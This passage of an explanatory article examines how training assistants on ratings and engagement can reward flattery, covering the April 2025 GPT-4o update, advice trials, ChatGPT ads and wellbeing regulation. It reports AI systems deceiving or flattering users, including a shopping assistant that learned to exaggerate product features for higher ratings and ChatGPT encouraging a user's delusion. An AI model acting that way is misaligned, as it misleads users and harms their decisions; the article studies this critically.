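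Still, a company could measure an effect like this one. By the standard sample-size formula, detecting an effect of 0.20 standard deviations takes about 390 completed questionnaires in each group, while the 0.05 effects typical of feed changes take 6,300. A company whose assistant has hundreds of millions of users could easily collect that many. It would need to run the test for three weeks and ask people about their friends as well as about the assistant.

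The effects were not concentrated among people with few friends or unusual trust in AI, and Cheng and colleagues found no group that was unaffected. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that flattery affects the median user as well as the vulnerable people in the news reports. They may be right, but a study of this size can miss moderate differences between subgroups.

An assistant can also win people's trust without flattering them, though it is unclear whether this benefits them. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a randomised trial with 2,302 UK residents, most of whom spent twenty minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. A control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed its advice, as did 59.5% of the control group,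 presumably on matters such as what to read or cook next. Even among those who described their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice.

The advice was mostly sound. A filter checked each message before the participant saw it, and the researchers' later review found that 0.09% of messages might have contained harmful advice. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one of these messages. But people who got advice had lower wellbeing for a time than those who had chatted about hobbies, and the two groups did not differ at the follow-up.

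In this trial, the share of people who followed the advice rose by 16 percentage points with no corresponding gain in wellbeing. A company could easily take such a rise as proof that its assistant is useful, because it records what people did later, which sounds like a better measure than a thumbs click. But the trial can't rule out a modest benefit. If its nine groups were about equal in size, the control group had roughly 256 people, and a comparison with everyone else would reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.19 standard deviations, or somewhat less after adjusting for how people felt at the start. By comparison, six weeks away from Facebook improved mood by 0.06 standard deviations. One conversation that helped someone decide to see a doctor might also matter a lot to that person without changing the average on a wellbeing questionnaire.

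The same limits apply to Ibrahim and colleagues' finding of no effect on mood, which came from a study with about 340 people in each group. They note that their result agrees with other recent studies over similar periods, including the trial by Luettgau and colleagues. Surveys have linked frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression, but anxious or depressed people have more reason to seek such conversations, and a survey can't show which came first.

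### When the measures agree

Engagement and wellbeing sometimes rise together. Luettgau and colleagues gave some versions of the assistant access to participants' earlier questionnaire answers about themselves. People followed these versions' advice more often (77.7% against 73.6%) and reported higher wellbeing at the follow-up than people whose assistant lacked this information. Advice that fits someone's circumstances is more useful and more persuasive, so a company that judged personalisation by how often people followed the advice would have made the right choice for their wellbeing here. This causal result comes from the same trial that found no overall benefit of advice over a chat about hobbies, and the evidence for the two findings is about equally strong.

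In the Claude data, people also gave lower ratings to conversations whose advice they had come to regret. This fits Chai's finding that low ratings are more informative than high ones.

Companionship is harder to judge. Denton and colleagues cite research in which AI companions reduced loneliness and improved several aspects of long-term wellbeing among people who already had a moderate number of social ties. They also describe people who rehearsed a difficult conversation with an AI and went into the real one with more confidence. For such users, return visits are a sign that the product works. Other studies in the same review connect sustained use with dependence and social withdrawal. The obvious way to reconcile these findings is that companions help people who have other company and harm those who use them as a replacement. A retention figure counts both groups together, so it would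 rise whether new regular users were practising for conversations with people or avoiding them.

Ratings may also fail to show whether an assistant helps people learn. Denton and colleagues write that relying on AI to cover a skill gap can create a false sense of competence and weaken real understanding, but that careful design, with support suited to the learner, can improve learning over time. A student may give the same thumbs-up to an assistant that writes the essay and to one that teaches essay-writing, or may prefer the first because it is quicker.

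### What does training on feedback reward?

This matters more when companies train on ratings instead of only collecting them. Training then favors short-term signals because later results are hard to trace to particular replies, which Anderson and colleagues describe as a credit-assignment problem. If someone has 200 conversations with an assistant over a year and then regrets a career change, it is hard to tell which reply should lose points. Each thumbs click belongs to a particular conversation, so training will follow the clicks unless the designers add something to limit this.

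Companies mostly don't train on raw clicks alone. They often train a preference model, a second network that learns from people's comparisons of replies and then scores new ones. Sharma and colleagues tested whether such a model would reward an assistant for taking over users' judgement. They had Claude write 3,600 situations in which an assistant might do this, and kept the 360 most likely to produce the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and another Claude model marked those that encouraged the problem, such as a reply that gave a moral verdict when it could have asked what the user valued. The researchers then used the preference model to select the highest-scoring reply from increasingly large sets of these replies.

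Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of replies are bad and a preference model picks one reply from four. If the model always favoured bad replies, it would pick one whenever at least one of the four was bad, which happens 1 − 0.6⁴ = 87% of the time. If it always avoided them, it would pick a bad reply only when all four were bad, which happens 0.4⁴ = 2.6% of the time. If its choices were unrelated to whether a reply was bad, it would pick a bad one 40% of the time, however many replies it chose from.

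Anthropic's preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, behaved much like a model that neither favoured nor penalised bad replies. The share of bad replies did not change substantially as the number of replies grew. This is more reassuring than the thumbs data, which would suggest a model that favoured bad replies. It is also a little worrying, because a signal that does not penalise bad replies does nothing to correct them.

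The test used artificial situations chosen to be difficult, and only one company's preference model. Picking the best of 32 replies is also much weaker optimisation than reinforcement learning, which can push a model towards replies it would otherwise almost never write. A preference model with a slight bias might therefore look neutral when used to pick among 32 replies but have a visible effect when used in reinforcement learning. Even the weaker method can change what users do, as Chai's experiment showed.

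It is unclear whether training has already changed assistants in this way. In the rated Claude conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for one of the three problems rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before June, but a new release alone would not explain a rise over several months. Users may also have grown more willing to confide in an assistant. And as models made fewer plain mistakes, complaints about mistakes may have become a smaller part of the feedback, making personal conversations a larger part.

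## Where does the comparison between feeds and assistants hold, and where does it fail?

Ratings can mislead the makers of an assistant much as clicks misled YouTube. *Architectural Wisdom* (Chang, 2026), a position paper, treats the two cases as the same failure. A feed built to maximise engagement and an assistant trained on people's preferences both have objectives that ignore later consequences and everyone who isn't using the product. This description fits Facebook's points for comments and the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 equally well. But how closely assistants resemble feeds also depends on what their makers earn from extra use and on how the products work.

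### What extra use is worth

The longer people spend on Instagram, the more ads Meta can show them. A ChatGPT Plus subscriber pays $20 a month regardless of how many messages they send, and each message adds to OpenAI's computing costs. The most profitable subscribers are therefore those who keep renewing but seldom use the assistant. Free users also add costs with every message and, until 2026, brought in no revenue unless they later subscribed.

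Subscriptions still reward a company for pleasing people. ChatGPT had no ads when OpenAI launched the flattering update, or when Turley set the goal of 5% more daily users. A subscriber attached to a model renews as reliably as one who finds it useful. When users protested at losing GPT-4o, OpenAI brought it back for paying users.

Businesses often pay for AI assistants by usage. Anthropic's revenue is largely usage-based, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, so the company earns more when its customers use Claude more. But a business sees the bill, and its managers can judge whether the work was worth the money. Anthropic also has a reason to want individuals to like Claude. Its stock-market prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, calls them a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", because people who use Claude on their own then push for it at work. The New Republic's *Anthropic's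 Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) notes that the prospectus also describes the effects of regular use on mental health and social behaviour as "not yet fully understood".

Computing costs are also becoming a weaker reason for assistant makers to limit use. Morningstar data cited in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* show the price of processing text falling by 97% between the end of 2024 and October 2026. Prices can fall without costs falling, but a drop this large suggests that an extra message now costs the assistant's maker much less.

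### Advertising in ChatGPT

In October 2024 Sam Altman told an audience at Harvard that he hated ads and saw them as a "last resort". He said they "fundamentally misalign a user's incentives" with the company's, according to Tubefilter's *OpenAI's CEO said ads were a last resort business model* (2026). On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads on the free version of ChatGPT and on Go, an $8-a-month subscription.

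In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI said that labeled ads would appear below the answers and would not influence them, and that advertisers would not see conversations. It also said it would show no ads to users it believed to be under 18, or near topics such as health, mental health and politics. The company wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

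A columnist in Advisor Perspectives (2026) thought this last promise would be harder to keep than the ones about labels and privacy. It is also narrower than it looks, because OpenAI can avoid optimising for minutes and still choose the version of ChatGPT that brings more people back each day, as it did with the April 2025 update.

A rough calculation shows how advertising changes the value of a free conversation. The analysts New Street Research estimate that a fifth of ChatGPT conversations carry ads this year and that a click brings in about $5, though they suspect the second figure is too high. If, to invent a number, one ad in a hundred gets a click, the average conversation earns:

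0.20 × 0.01 × $5 = $0.01

Any conversation that costs less than a cent to produce now makes a profit instead of a loss. New Street forecasts that commercial conversations will rise about eightfold, from 45.9 billion this year to nearly 380 billion in 2030, while the share of conversations with ads will rise only from 20% to 28% (Digiday, *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem*, 2026). The total number of conversations would therefore have to grow almost sixfold. This is an outside forecast, not OpenAI's plan, but it implies that ad revenue will depend mainly on people using ChatGPT much more.

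Advertisers mostly pay OpenAI for clicks or results rather than views, so a user choosing a laptop is worth far more to them than one talking through a break-up. OpenAI also keeps ads out of conversations about mental health. This gives OpenAI a more direct incentive to encourage shopping on ChatGPT than to encourage emotional dependence.

The two are hard to separate in practice, because the system that picks the ads uses the whole conversation. For users who choose personalised ads, it can also use non-sensitive information from past conversations. OpenAI gives the example of a runner who asks general questions about training for a race, then asks about shoes several messages later. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* reports that this system has its own models and code, separate from the model that writes the answers. That design,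 which no outsider has verified, would stop advertisers from influencing answers, but it would not remove the incentive to keep the runner talking until shoes come up.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had worked for two years on how OpenAI built and priced its models, resigned on 9 February 2026, as ads arrived in ChatGPT. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that her New York Times essay was titled "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit." She argued that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious doubts because they thought it had no ulterior motive, and that the company was "building an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules". She did not object to advertising as such, or claim that OpenAI was already breaking its promises.

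She proposed either independent oversight with binding powers or a trust that would control users' data and have a legal duty to act in their interests. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented 'Archive of Human Candor' Is Dangerous* argued that independent oversight might not work, since Meta set up an oversight board and then routinely ignored it.

Anthropic explained in *Claude is a space to think* why it chose to keep Claude free of ads. In its example, an assistant without ads would look for the cause of a user's trouble sleeping, while one with ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic argued that even ads kept apart from the answers give a company a reason to increase time spent and return visits, although "the most useful AI interaction might be a short one". It added that advertising incentives tend to expand once they become part of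 a company's revenue targets.

Anthropic also profits from this position. Its Super Bowl commercials mocked ads in chatbots, and Claude's daily downloads more than tripled within weeks, peaking at about 225,000, according to AdExchanger's *In OpenAI's Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*. The company could still change its position, and has promised only to explain its reasons if it does.

OpenAI's best argument for advertising is that it widens access. Benji Shomair, who runs ChatGPT's monetization and previously helped build Meta's ads business, argues that far more people will want the technology than will ever pay for it. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that by the end of August, ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year and ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. That is about a dollar a year per user. Ads therefore pay for only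 a little free access so far, and OpenAI has a strong reason to earn more from each user.

The first months of ads in ChatGPT offer some evidence on Hitzig's prediction. The ads first appeared in a shaded box with a prominent "sponsored" label at the top. By October the box was gone and the label had moved to one side, according to AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats*. OpenAI maintains that people "shouldn't have to guess whether something is an ad". The new labeling is the kind of gradual change that Hitzig and Anthropic warned about, but nothing public shows that OpenAI has broken its promise about time spent. Outsiders can't check, because the company doesn't publish the results of its launch tests.

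Users are also unlikely to enforce the promise by leaving. In a Forrester survey that Gizmodo cites, 83% said they would keep using free ChatGPT with ads. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported in March that the ads had no effect on the company's measures of trust and that few people dismissed them. Such figures call for caution, because in Meta's long comparison with users who see no ads, the ads barely reduced use even though the researchers estimated that they made people worse off every day.

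### Choosing posts and writing replies

Much of the damage from feeds came through the people who make their content. YouTube's Reply Girls made videos to win clicks, BuzzFeed's staff felt pressure to publish posts that started arguments, and a Polish party made its posts more negative. An assistant has no creators who adapt to its objective. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering update, the replies changed for everyone within about a day, whereas Facebook could not have changed its publishers' habits that quickly.

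An assistant is also easier to test than a feed because it has no content creators. Facebook's holdout group also saw the angrier posts that publishers had begun to write, so comparing it with other users could not detect that harm. With an assistant, only one group gets the new model's replies, so a test that measured the right outcomes would detect most of the difference.

However, training takes over part of the creators' role. A feed can show only what somebody has already made, but an assistant writes for one person at a time and can support a belief that nobody else holds. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe how ChatGPT convinced a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet, and advised him to contact national security agencies. No video could have told him that, because nobody else knew about the formula. The conversation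 was also private, so no commenters could contradict ChatGPT.

An assistant's maker can also write down how it should behave and train it accordingly, as Anthropic does with Claude's constitution. YouTube had written guidelines too, but it could use them only to rank or remove other people's videos, not to change what the videos said. An instruction can change an assistant's manner directly, as the experiments with flattering and neutral versions of GPT-4o showed. But although OpenAI's rules already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, they had little effect because no launch test checked for it and one of the reward signals worked against them.

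The comparison with feeds is weakest where users can check the result. A program runs or crashes, and someone who asked for a summary can compare it with the original. Anderson and colleagues, who want assistants trained for wellbeing, accept immediate preference as a reasonable objective for coding, summarising and looking things up. They want a different objective for advice on relationships or hard decisions, where a reply shapes what someone believes and does after the conversation ends. OpenAI estimates that few messages concern companionship or emotional issues, so most use falls outside the area of greatest concern, but with a billion weekly users, the rest still involves many people.

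A correct result can still harm the user in ways that ratings don't capture. Denton and colleagues note that people need expertise to write good instructions for an AI and catch its mistakes, and that relying on AI can erode that expertise. They also cite evidence that assistants push people towards similar ideas. A programmer who accepts working code from an assistant every day for a year has good reason to rate it highly each time but may still end the year worse at programming. Whether that matters depends on whether the programmer will need the skill, which can't be determined from the code or the ratings.

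### When does asking users help?

YouTube began asking viewers for ratings because clicks had misled it. Users' ratings also helped mislead OpenAI, though the two companies asked for them in very different ways.

| | YouTube's surveys | Thumbs clicks on ChatGPT, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Viewers whom YouTube picks | Users who choose to click |
| When | Up to a week after watching, in one version | Usually straight after the reply |
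| About what | A video the viewer has watched | A reply whose advice the user may not have tried |
| What the company does with the answers | Chooses among existing videos | Changes how the model writes, and judges the result |

Asking people to rate what they were shown or told works best when they already know the answer. A viewer who clicked on a video that promised a knockout and got a man talking in his living room knows at once that it was a waste of time. Someone whose assistant has just told them that their plan to confront a colleague is justified doesn't yet know how the colleague will react. Ratings of Claude's conversations fit this explanation, since people gave lower ratings when they had acted on advice and regretted it, but not when they had come away with false beliefs they still held.

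Asking someone other than the user can also help. OpenAI's testers felt that something was off about the April update, while users in the A/B test liked it. The testers' experience may explain the difference, but they also weren't hearing praise for their own business ideas or their side of a quarrel.

The last row of the table probably matters most. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that people rate a reply by this rule:

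rating = 0.6 × usefulness + 0.4 × warmth

Suppose also that a model's replies vary more in usefulness, with a standard deviation of 1, than in warmth, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the two are unrelated, ratings and usefulness have a correlation of 0.98, so a company could rely almost completely on ratings to tell which replies were useful.

Now the company trains the model to raise its ratings. Making every reply 2 points warmer adds 0.8 to the rating, while making every reply 1 point more useful adds 0.6 and is much harder, so training will mostly add warmth. Users rate as honestly as before, but a higher rating no longer means a more useful reply. YouTube's recommender is more limited because it can only pick from existing videos, although creators may eventually learn what earns high ratings.

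OpenAI also used thumbs clicks twice, first to train the update and then to help judge it in the A/B test. A test that relies on a training signal can't reveal a fault in that signal. YouTube's published results have a milder form of this weakness, because the company ranks videos partly by predicted satisfaction and then reports gains in valued watch time.

Anderson and colleagues propose asking consenting users how things turned out days or weeks after a conversation, with established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. They would use the answers first to evaluate models and, only after checking that they measure the right thing, to train them. A company that trained on the answers would need a separate measure, not used in training, to tell whether the model had learned to help people or only to make them report that it had.

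One objection is that such follow-ups would be noisy and intrusive. A company that asks whether you left your husband is collecting more sensitive data than one that counts clicks, and Hitzig's warning about the archive of confidences would apply to the answers. Anderson and colleagues reply that the data should be minimal and voluntary, and that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which also affects people's lives, and nobody audits the effects. But people who volunteer for follow-ups may differ from those who don't, just as people who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down differ from those who don't.

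### Do return visits show that an assistant is useful?

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks return visits, arguing that people come back to what they find useful.

There is a reasonable case that return visits measure how useful an assistant is. An assistant does thousands of different jobs, and a person who gets bad help with one spreadsheet is less likely to bring another. People can easily download a rival, and the surge in Claude's downloads shows that they will try one. Return visits are also a better measure than time spent because they can't rise just because one conversation dragged on.

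Return visits can also rise for other reasons. Anderson and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Each comforting reply may be sensible, but after weeks of them the user has put off an honest look at the situation. Judged only by return visits, this person looks as well served as the one with the spreadsheets. OpenAI could better distinguish the two by checking whether people come back with a new task or the same worry, though that would mean analysing private conversations more closely.

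Some evidence links heavy use of assistants to worse wellbeing. OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users in late 2024 and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people with the worst mental and social outcomes were, on average, those who used it most. Lonely people may have used it more, so this doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed them, but a team that assumes its most frequent users are its most satisfied could be wrong.

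A commentator in Psychiatric Times (2025) called "healthy engagement", OpenAI's name for its aim, a "deceptive euphemism" for a more flattering and addictive model. That goes beyond the evidence, since nobody has shown that OpenAI intended to make people dependent. OpenAI's statement mentions both whether people did what they came for and whether they came back. The first would be a better target, but it is harder to measure, and companies have repeatedly ended up managing by the easier number.

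### Who decides what is good for a user?

Before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI's staff argued about whether Replika, an app for creating AI friends, should be allowed to use the company's model. In 2020 many Replika users were falling in love with their companions. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, thought it risky to let Replika use the model, while others argued that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together, but the argument returned in 2025, when some users found the safer GPT-5 cold and felt that OpenAI had taken away a friend.

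Paternalism is a more serious worry for assistants than for feeds. A feed with fewer angry posts leaves people to draw their own conclusions, but an assistant gives advice, and most people in the British trial said later that they had followed it. If a company trained its assistant on its own idea of a good life, the assistant might steer millions of people towards the same choices about work, marriage or religion.

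A company that trains an assistant on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks is also making a choice, because it favours what people want at the end of a conversation over what they may want a month later. An assistant can be candid without controlling the user. If it points out the flaws in a business plan, the owner is better informed and still free to go ahead. Refusing to discuss the plan or cutting the conversation short takes something away from the owner, so it needs a stronger justification.

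Anderson and colleagues try to address the worry by making the wellbeing mode optional. A user could choose a concierge that does as asked, a collaborator that thinks a problem through with them, or a coach that challenges them. The coach would explain its objections in terms of the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it or switch modes.

The weakness of this proposal is that few people change settings, as Meta found when it let users hide like counts. In one experiment, more than half of the participants chose the assistant that flattered them from three unlabelled ones. The people who would gain most from a coach may be the least likely to choose one. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels also steer people, and want companies to audit them.

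Chang's answer is to let people set rules for themselves in advance. When Allcott and colleagues offered phone users a tool for limiting their own screen time, most used it. A user could similarly ask an assistant, on a calm day, to point out when they have sought the same reassurance three times in a week. Chang adds that a system should not honour every later request to undo such a rule, because the user may by then be under the influence that the rule was meant to resist. Somebody then has to judge whether the user is under that influence or has changed their mind, and if the company makes that judgement, the original worry about paternalism returns.

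## What have AI companies and lawmakers changed?

Before the flattering update of April 2025, the tests that could block an OpenAI launch mostly covered direct harms, such as a model helping a malicious user. OpenAI also measured problems like deception, but mainly to track progress. In its 2 May account of the update, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch. It said it would act on testers' judgement if necessary, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".

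The company also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy tests to its release process and list known limitations with each update. It would let volunteers try a model before launch "in some cases". Volunteers are less representative of users than the people in an A/B test, but they know they are testing something and can compare their experiences, as the public did in April.

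### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

The promise to block launches is the hardest to check, because a company rarely announces a model it decided not to release. There is more evidence about testing. OpenAI reported a sycophancy score of 0.052 for GPT-5, down from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, in its system card, the safety report it published with the model in August 2025. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* also reports that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance. These are the company's own measurements, as are nearly all the figures that follow.

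OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an October 2025 update to GPT-5, made with help from more than 170 clinicians. The company defined emotional reliance as a pattern in which someone shows signs of exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. It trained the model to encourage such people to have contact with others, and measured the result in three ways.

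| How OpenAI measured the update | Compared with | Result on emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from real ChatGPT traffic | GPT-5 of August 2025 | About 80% fewer responses that fell short of its rules |
| Automated grading of over 1,000 difficult conversations | GPT-5 of August 2025 | 97% of responses followed the rules, up from 50% |
| Clinicians' grading of 507 responses | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired responses |

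The clinicians saw by far the smallest improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives more exact automated scores of 0.507 and 0.976, which means the failure rate fell by about 95%. If GPT-5 was already better than GPT-4o in August, as OpenAI says, the clinicians should have seen a bigger drop than the automated graders, but the drop they saw was less than half the size. The two groups of conversations may have differed in difficulty, or the model may have learned to satisfy the automated graders better than it satisfied people. Clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so their judgement is not an exact standard either.

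OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment, or about 1.2 million of its 800 million users at the time. Because such signs are rare, even a low rate of false positives can distort the estimate. In a hypothetical group of one million users, 1,500 of whom are attached, a detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others would flag 1,200 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change significantly.

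Steven Adler, who worked at OpenAI for four years, wanted stronger evidence that the company had dealt with its users' mental health problems. "Prove it," he wrote, as quoted in Futurism's *Move Fast and Break Teens*. The October figures are a partial answer. They show that the model follows OpenAI's rules more often in conversations OpenAI considers risky, but not whether the people in those conversations became less dependent on ChatGPT or saw more of their friends.

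OpenAI also said it would test every future model for emotional reliance as part of its standard safety checks. It has continued to publish such tests, but a worse score doesn't always stop a launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant after finding that it did slightly worse than the October model on difficult mental health conversations, though better than the August one, according to the system card. No company can refuse every small decline, but small declines can add up over several releases, as probably happened with the flattery in GPT-4o. Comparing each model with the best earlier score, as well as the latest one, would reveal this kind of drift.

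OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* (2026) contains its first dedicated evaluations for users under 18, along with mental health tests in which a simulated user tries to draw out bad responses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra scored higher than its predecessor in all six categories of the teenage tests, including emotional reliance, although the largest gains were in other categories. OpenAI also trained Astra not to present itself to teenagers as a substitute for real relationships. The tests again use unusually difficult cases, so the scores don't show how often the models respond badly in ordinary use.

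### What OpenAI says it is aiming for

In August 2025 OpenAI said it measured success by "whether you leave the product having done what you came for", and that less time in ChatGPT was often a sign that the product had worked. In the same post, the company committed to measuring usefulness over the long term but gave no figures for how often people did what they came for. Two months later Turley was circulating his target for daily active users.

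The post also announced product changes. In long sessions, ChatGPT would ask whether it was a good time for a break and offer two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". When someone asked whether to leave a partner, it would help them think the question through instead of answering it. The new approach to personal decisions could matter a lot because it changes the advice itself. Break reminders don't change the model, and the post gave no figures on whether they lead people to stop.

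Anderson and colleagues expect features added around a model to be a weak remedy if the company still trains the model for immediate approval. They argue that the features will keep conflicting with the training, and that later rounds of optimisation may gradually undo them.

OpenAI also set up a panel of outside experts in October 2025. It began with eight members, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council*, and by June 2026 OpenAI's announcement listed six. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* asks the panel to help "define and measure well-being". That could be important, because a company can't optimise for something it hasn't measured. But the panel only advises. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) states that the company remains responsible for its decisions, and gives the panel no power to delay a launch.

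### Other companies

Anthropic itself published the study that found above-average ratings for potentially harmful Claude conversations. Denton and colleagues at Google argue for training assistants towards longer-term outcomes, but their paper doesn't commit Google to any change.

Companies that offer AI characters have mostly changed who may use them. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18, and Meta said in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters. These restrictions protect teenagers more reliably than a reminder would, but they leave the product's objective unchanged for adults.

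### Asking for ratings after the outcome

The remedy with the best experimental support is to ask people for ratings after they know how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* by training shopping assistants. The assistant can see a table of three products, with the price and eight features of each. The customer needs one particular feature but can't see the table, so they have to ask.

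The researchers scored each customer's decision. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the needed feature scores −1. Otherwise the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, if someone needs an 8K television and the shop has suitable ones at $800 and $1,000, buying the $1,000 one scores 0.8.

A larger language model played the customers and compared the assistant's conversations. When it judged them as soon as they ended, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose during training, but the score for the quality of their decisions fell below zero. The assistant had learned to exaggerate, for example by claiming that televisions had 8K screens when none did. When the larger model simulated what happened after the purchase before judging, satisfaction and decision quality rose together.

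A customer's own forecast depends on what the assistant has just said, so an assistant can raise its rating by making the customer too hopeful. The simulator predicts the result of a purchase without relying on the assistant's claims, so exaggerating won't improve the predicted outcome, even if the simulator makes mistakes.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with an assistant trained either on immediate ratings or on ratings given after the outcome.

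| What the study measured | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning whether the product was suitable (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average decision score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test using only the immediate ratings would have found no meaningful difference between an assistant that misled people and one that didn't.

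The shopping experiment was an easy case in one respect, because the outcome was a fact in a table. A simulator would have to guess whether someone was right to confront their sister, and it might well make the same mistakes about families as the assistant. The participants also read prewritten replies and shopped for features that the researchers had assigned to them. Training on shopping alone did little to reduce flattery in general. The score on a standard sycophancy test, where lower is better, went from 0.685 to 0.667.

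Simulated hindsight takes little time. For each kind of task, the researchers used 10,000 training comparisons, all generated by a model. Real hindsight requires waiting for the consequences. It also rules out side-by-side comparison, because a person can follow only one of two pieces of advice. The company would have to compare different people who got different advice, which adds a lot of noise.

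A large company could still collect enough answers. If 5% of the people it asked agreed to a follow-up and 40% of those replied a month later, getting 10,000 replies would take 500,000 invitations, or 0.05% of a billion weekly users. The month-long delay is a harder problem because companies replace their models so often.

### Training for a longer horizon

Anderson and colleagues describe three signals that a company could use to train for longer-term outcomes. The easiest to obtain is a score for single replies, based on qualities that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as encouraging someone to see another person's side or offering comfort without endorsing their version of events. A company could start on this immediately, but someone would have to run long studies to check whether these replies leave people better off.

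A more expensive signal comes from a model that predicts, partway through a conversation, how it will eventually turn out. Suppose it predicts the chance that the user will later be glad of the conversation. The chance starts at 50%, falls to 40% after a flattering reply and rises to 65% after a candid question. The company can reward each reply with the change it causes:

reward for the flattering reply = 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10

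reward for the candid question = 0.65 − 0.40 = +0.25

The rewards add up to 0.15, the total change over the conversation, so the assistant earns no extra reward by upsetting someone and then making up for it, or by prolonging the conversation. This method helps a company work out which reply deserves credit, but the company still has to choose the right outcome to predict. The method is a surrogate index for conversations and can go wrong in the same ways as other surrogate indexes.

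The most expensive signal to collect is a comparison of whole conversations by how people felt about them afterwards, favouring those that led to less regret. Nobody has to trace the outcome to a particular reply, but the comparison needs many real follow-up answers.

Denton and colleagues also see difficulties in how companies organise the work. Diary studies and panels that follow people for months are hard to scale up. An assistant's effect is hard to isolate because it is only one of many influences on a person's life. The findings usually arrive too late to affect the model's training.

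### An optional wellbeing mode

Anderson and colleagues want every provider to offer at least one mode trained for long-term wellbeing, disclose what it optimises and rerun the same tests after each major update. The assistant would also watch for patterns across conversations, such as repeated requests for reassurance, lost sleep or growing certainty based on weak evidence. It could then slow down, point out the pattern and ask whether the user wanted a different kind of help.

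Comparing people who choose such a mode with people who don't would prove little about its effects. A company could instead offer the mode to a random half of its users and compare everyone in each half. But if only 10% of those offered it took it up, a benefit of 0.20 standard deviations for them would average only 0.02 across the whole group, and detecting that takes about 39,000 completed questionnaires in each half. A better design would randomise only the people who had asked for the mode, giving half of them access at once and the rest a month later. About 390 questionnaires in each group would then be enough to detect the 0.20 benefit. The test could finish in a month, though that would be too short to detect effects on something like a career or a marriage.

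### What the laws require

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Operators must tell users at the start of a conversation, and every three hours during a long one, that they are not talking to a human. They must also have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thinking and referring people to crisis services. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also requires a crisis protocol, which operators must publish. Every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. The law lets people sue if a violation harms them.

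Neither law limits what a company may optimise its chatbots for. An operator could choose whichever model brought lonely users back most often and still comply, provided it gave the reminders and handled crises properly. An early version of California's SB 243 would have made operators take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, but the final law left this out. Another bill, AB 1064, would have kept children from using companion chatbots that might foreseeably put engagement ahead of safety or validation ahead of the facts. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 because he thought it was so broad that it might in effect ban minors from using chatbots.

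In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the owner of Character.AI, to explain how they make money from user engagement and how they test their chatbots for harm to children. It issued the orders as part of an industry study, and they do not in themselves impose any new rules.

China has come closest to regulating what AI services are designed to achieve. Its rules on humanlike AI services took effect in July 2026. Its internet regulator's December 2025 draft included familiar measures, such as a reminder after two hours of continuous use, but also banned providers from making addiction or the replacement of social contact a design goal. It told providers to assess how dependent their users were becoming and to intervene when they found signs of addiction.

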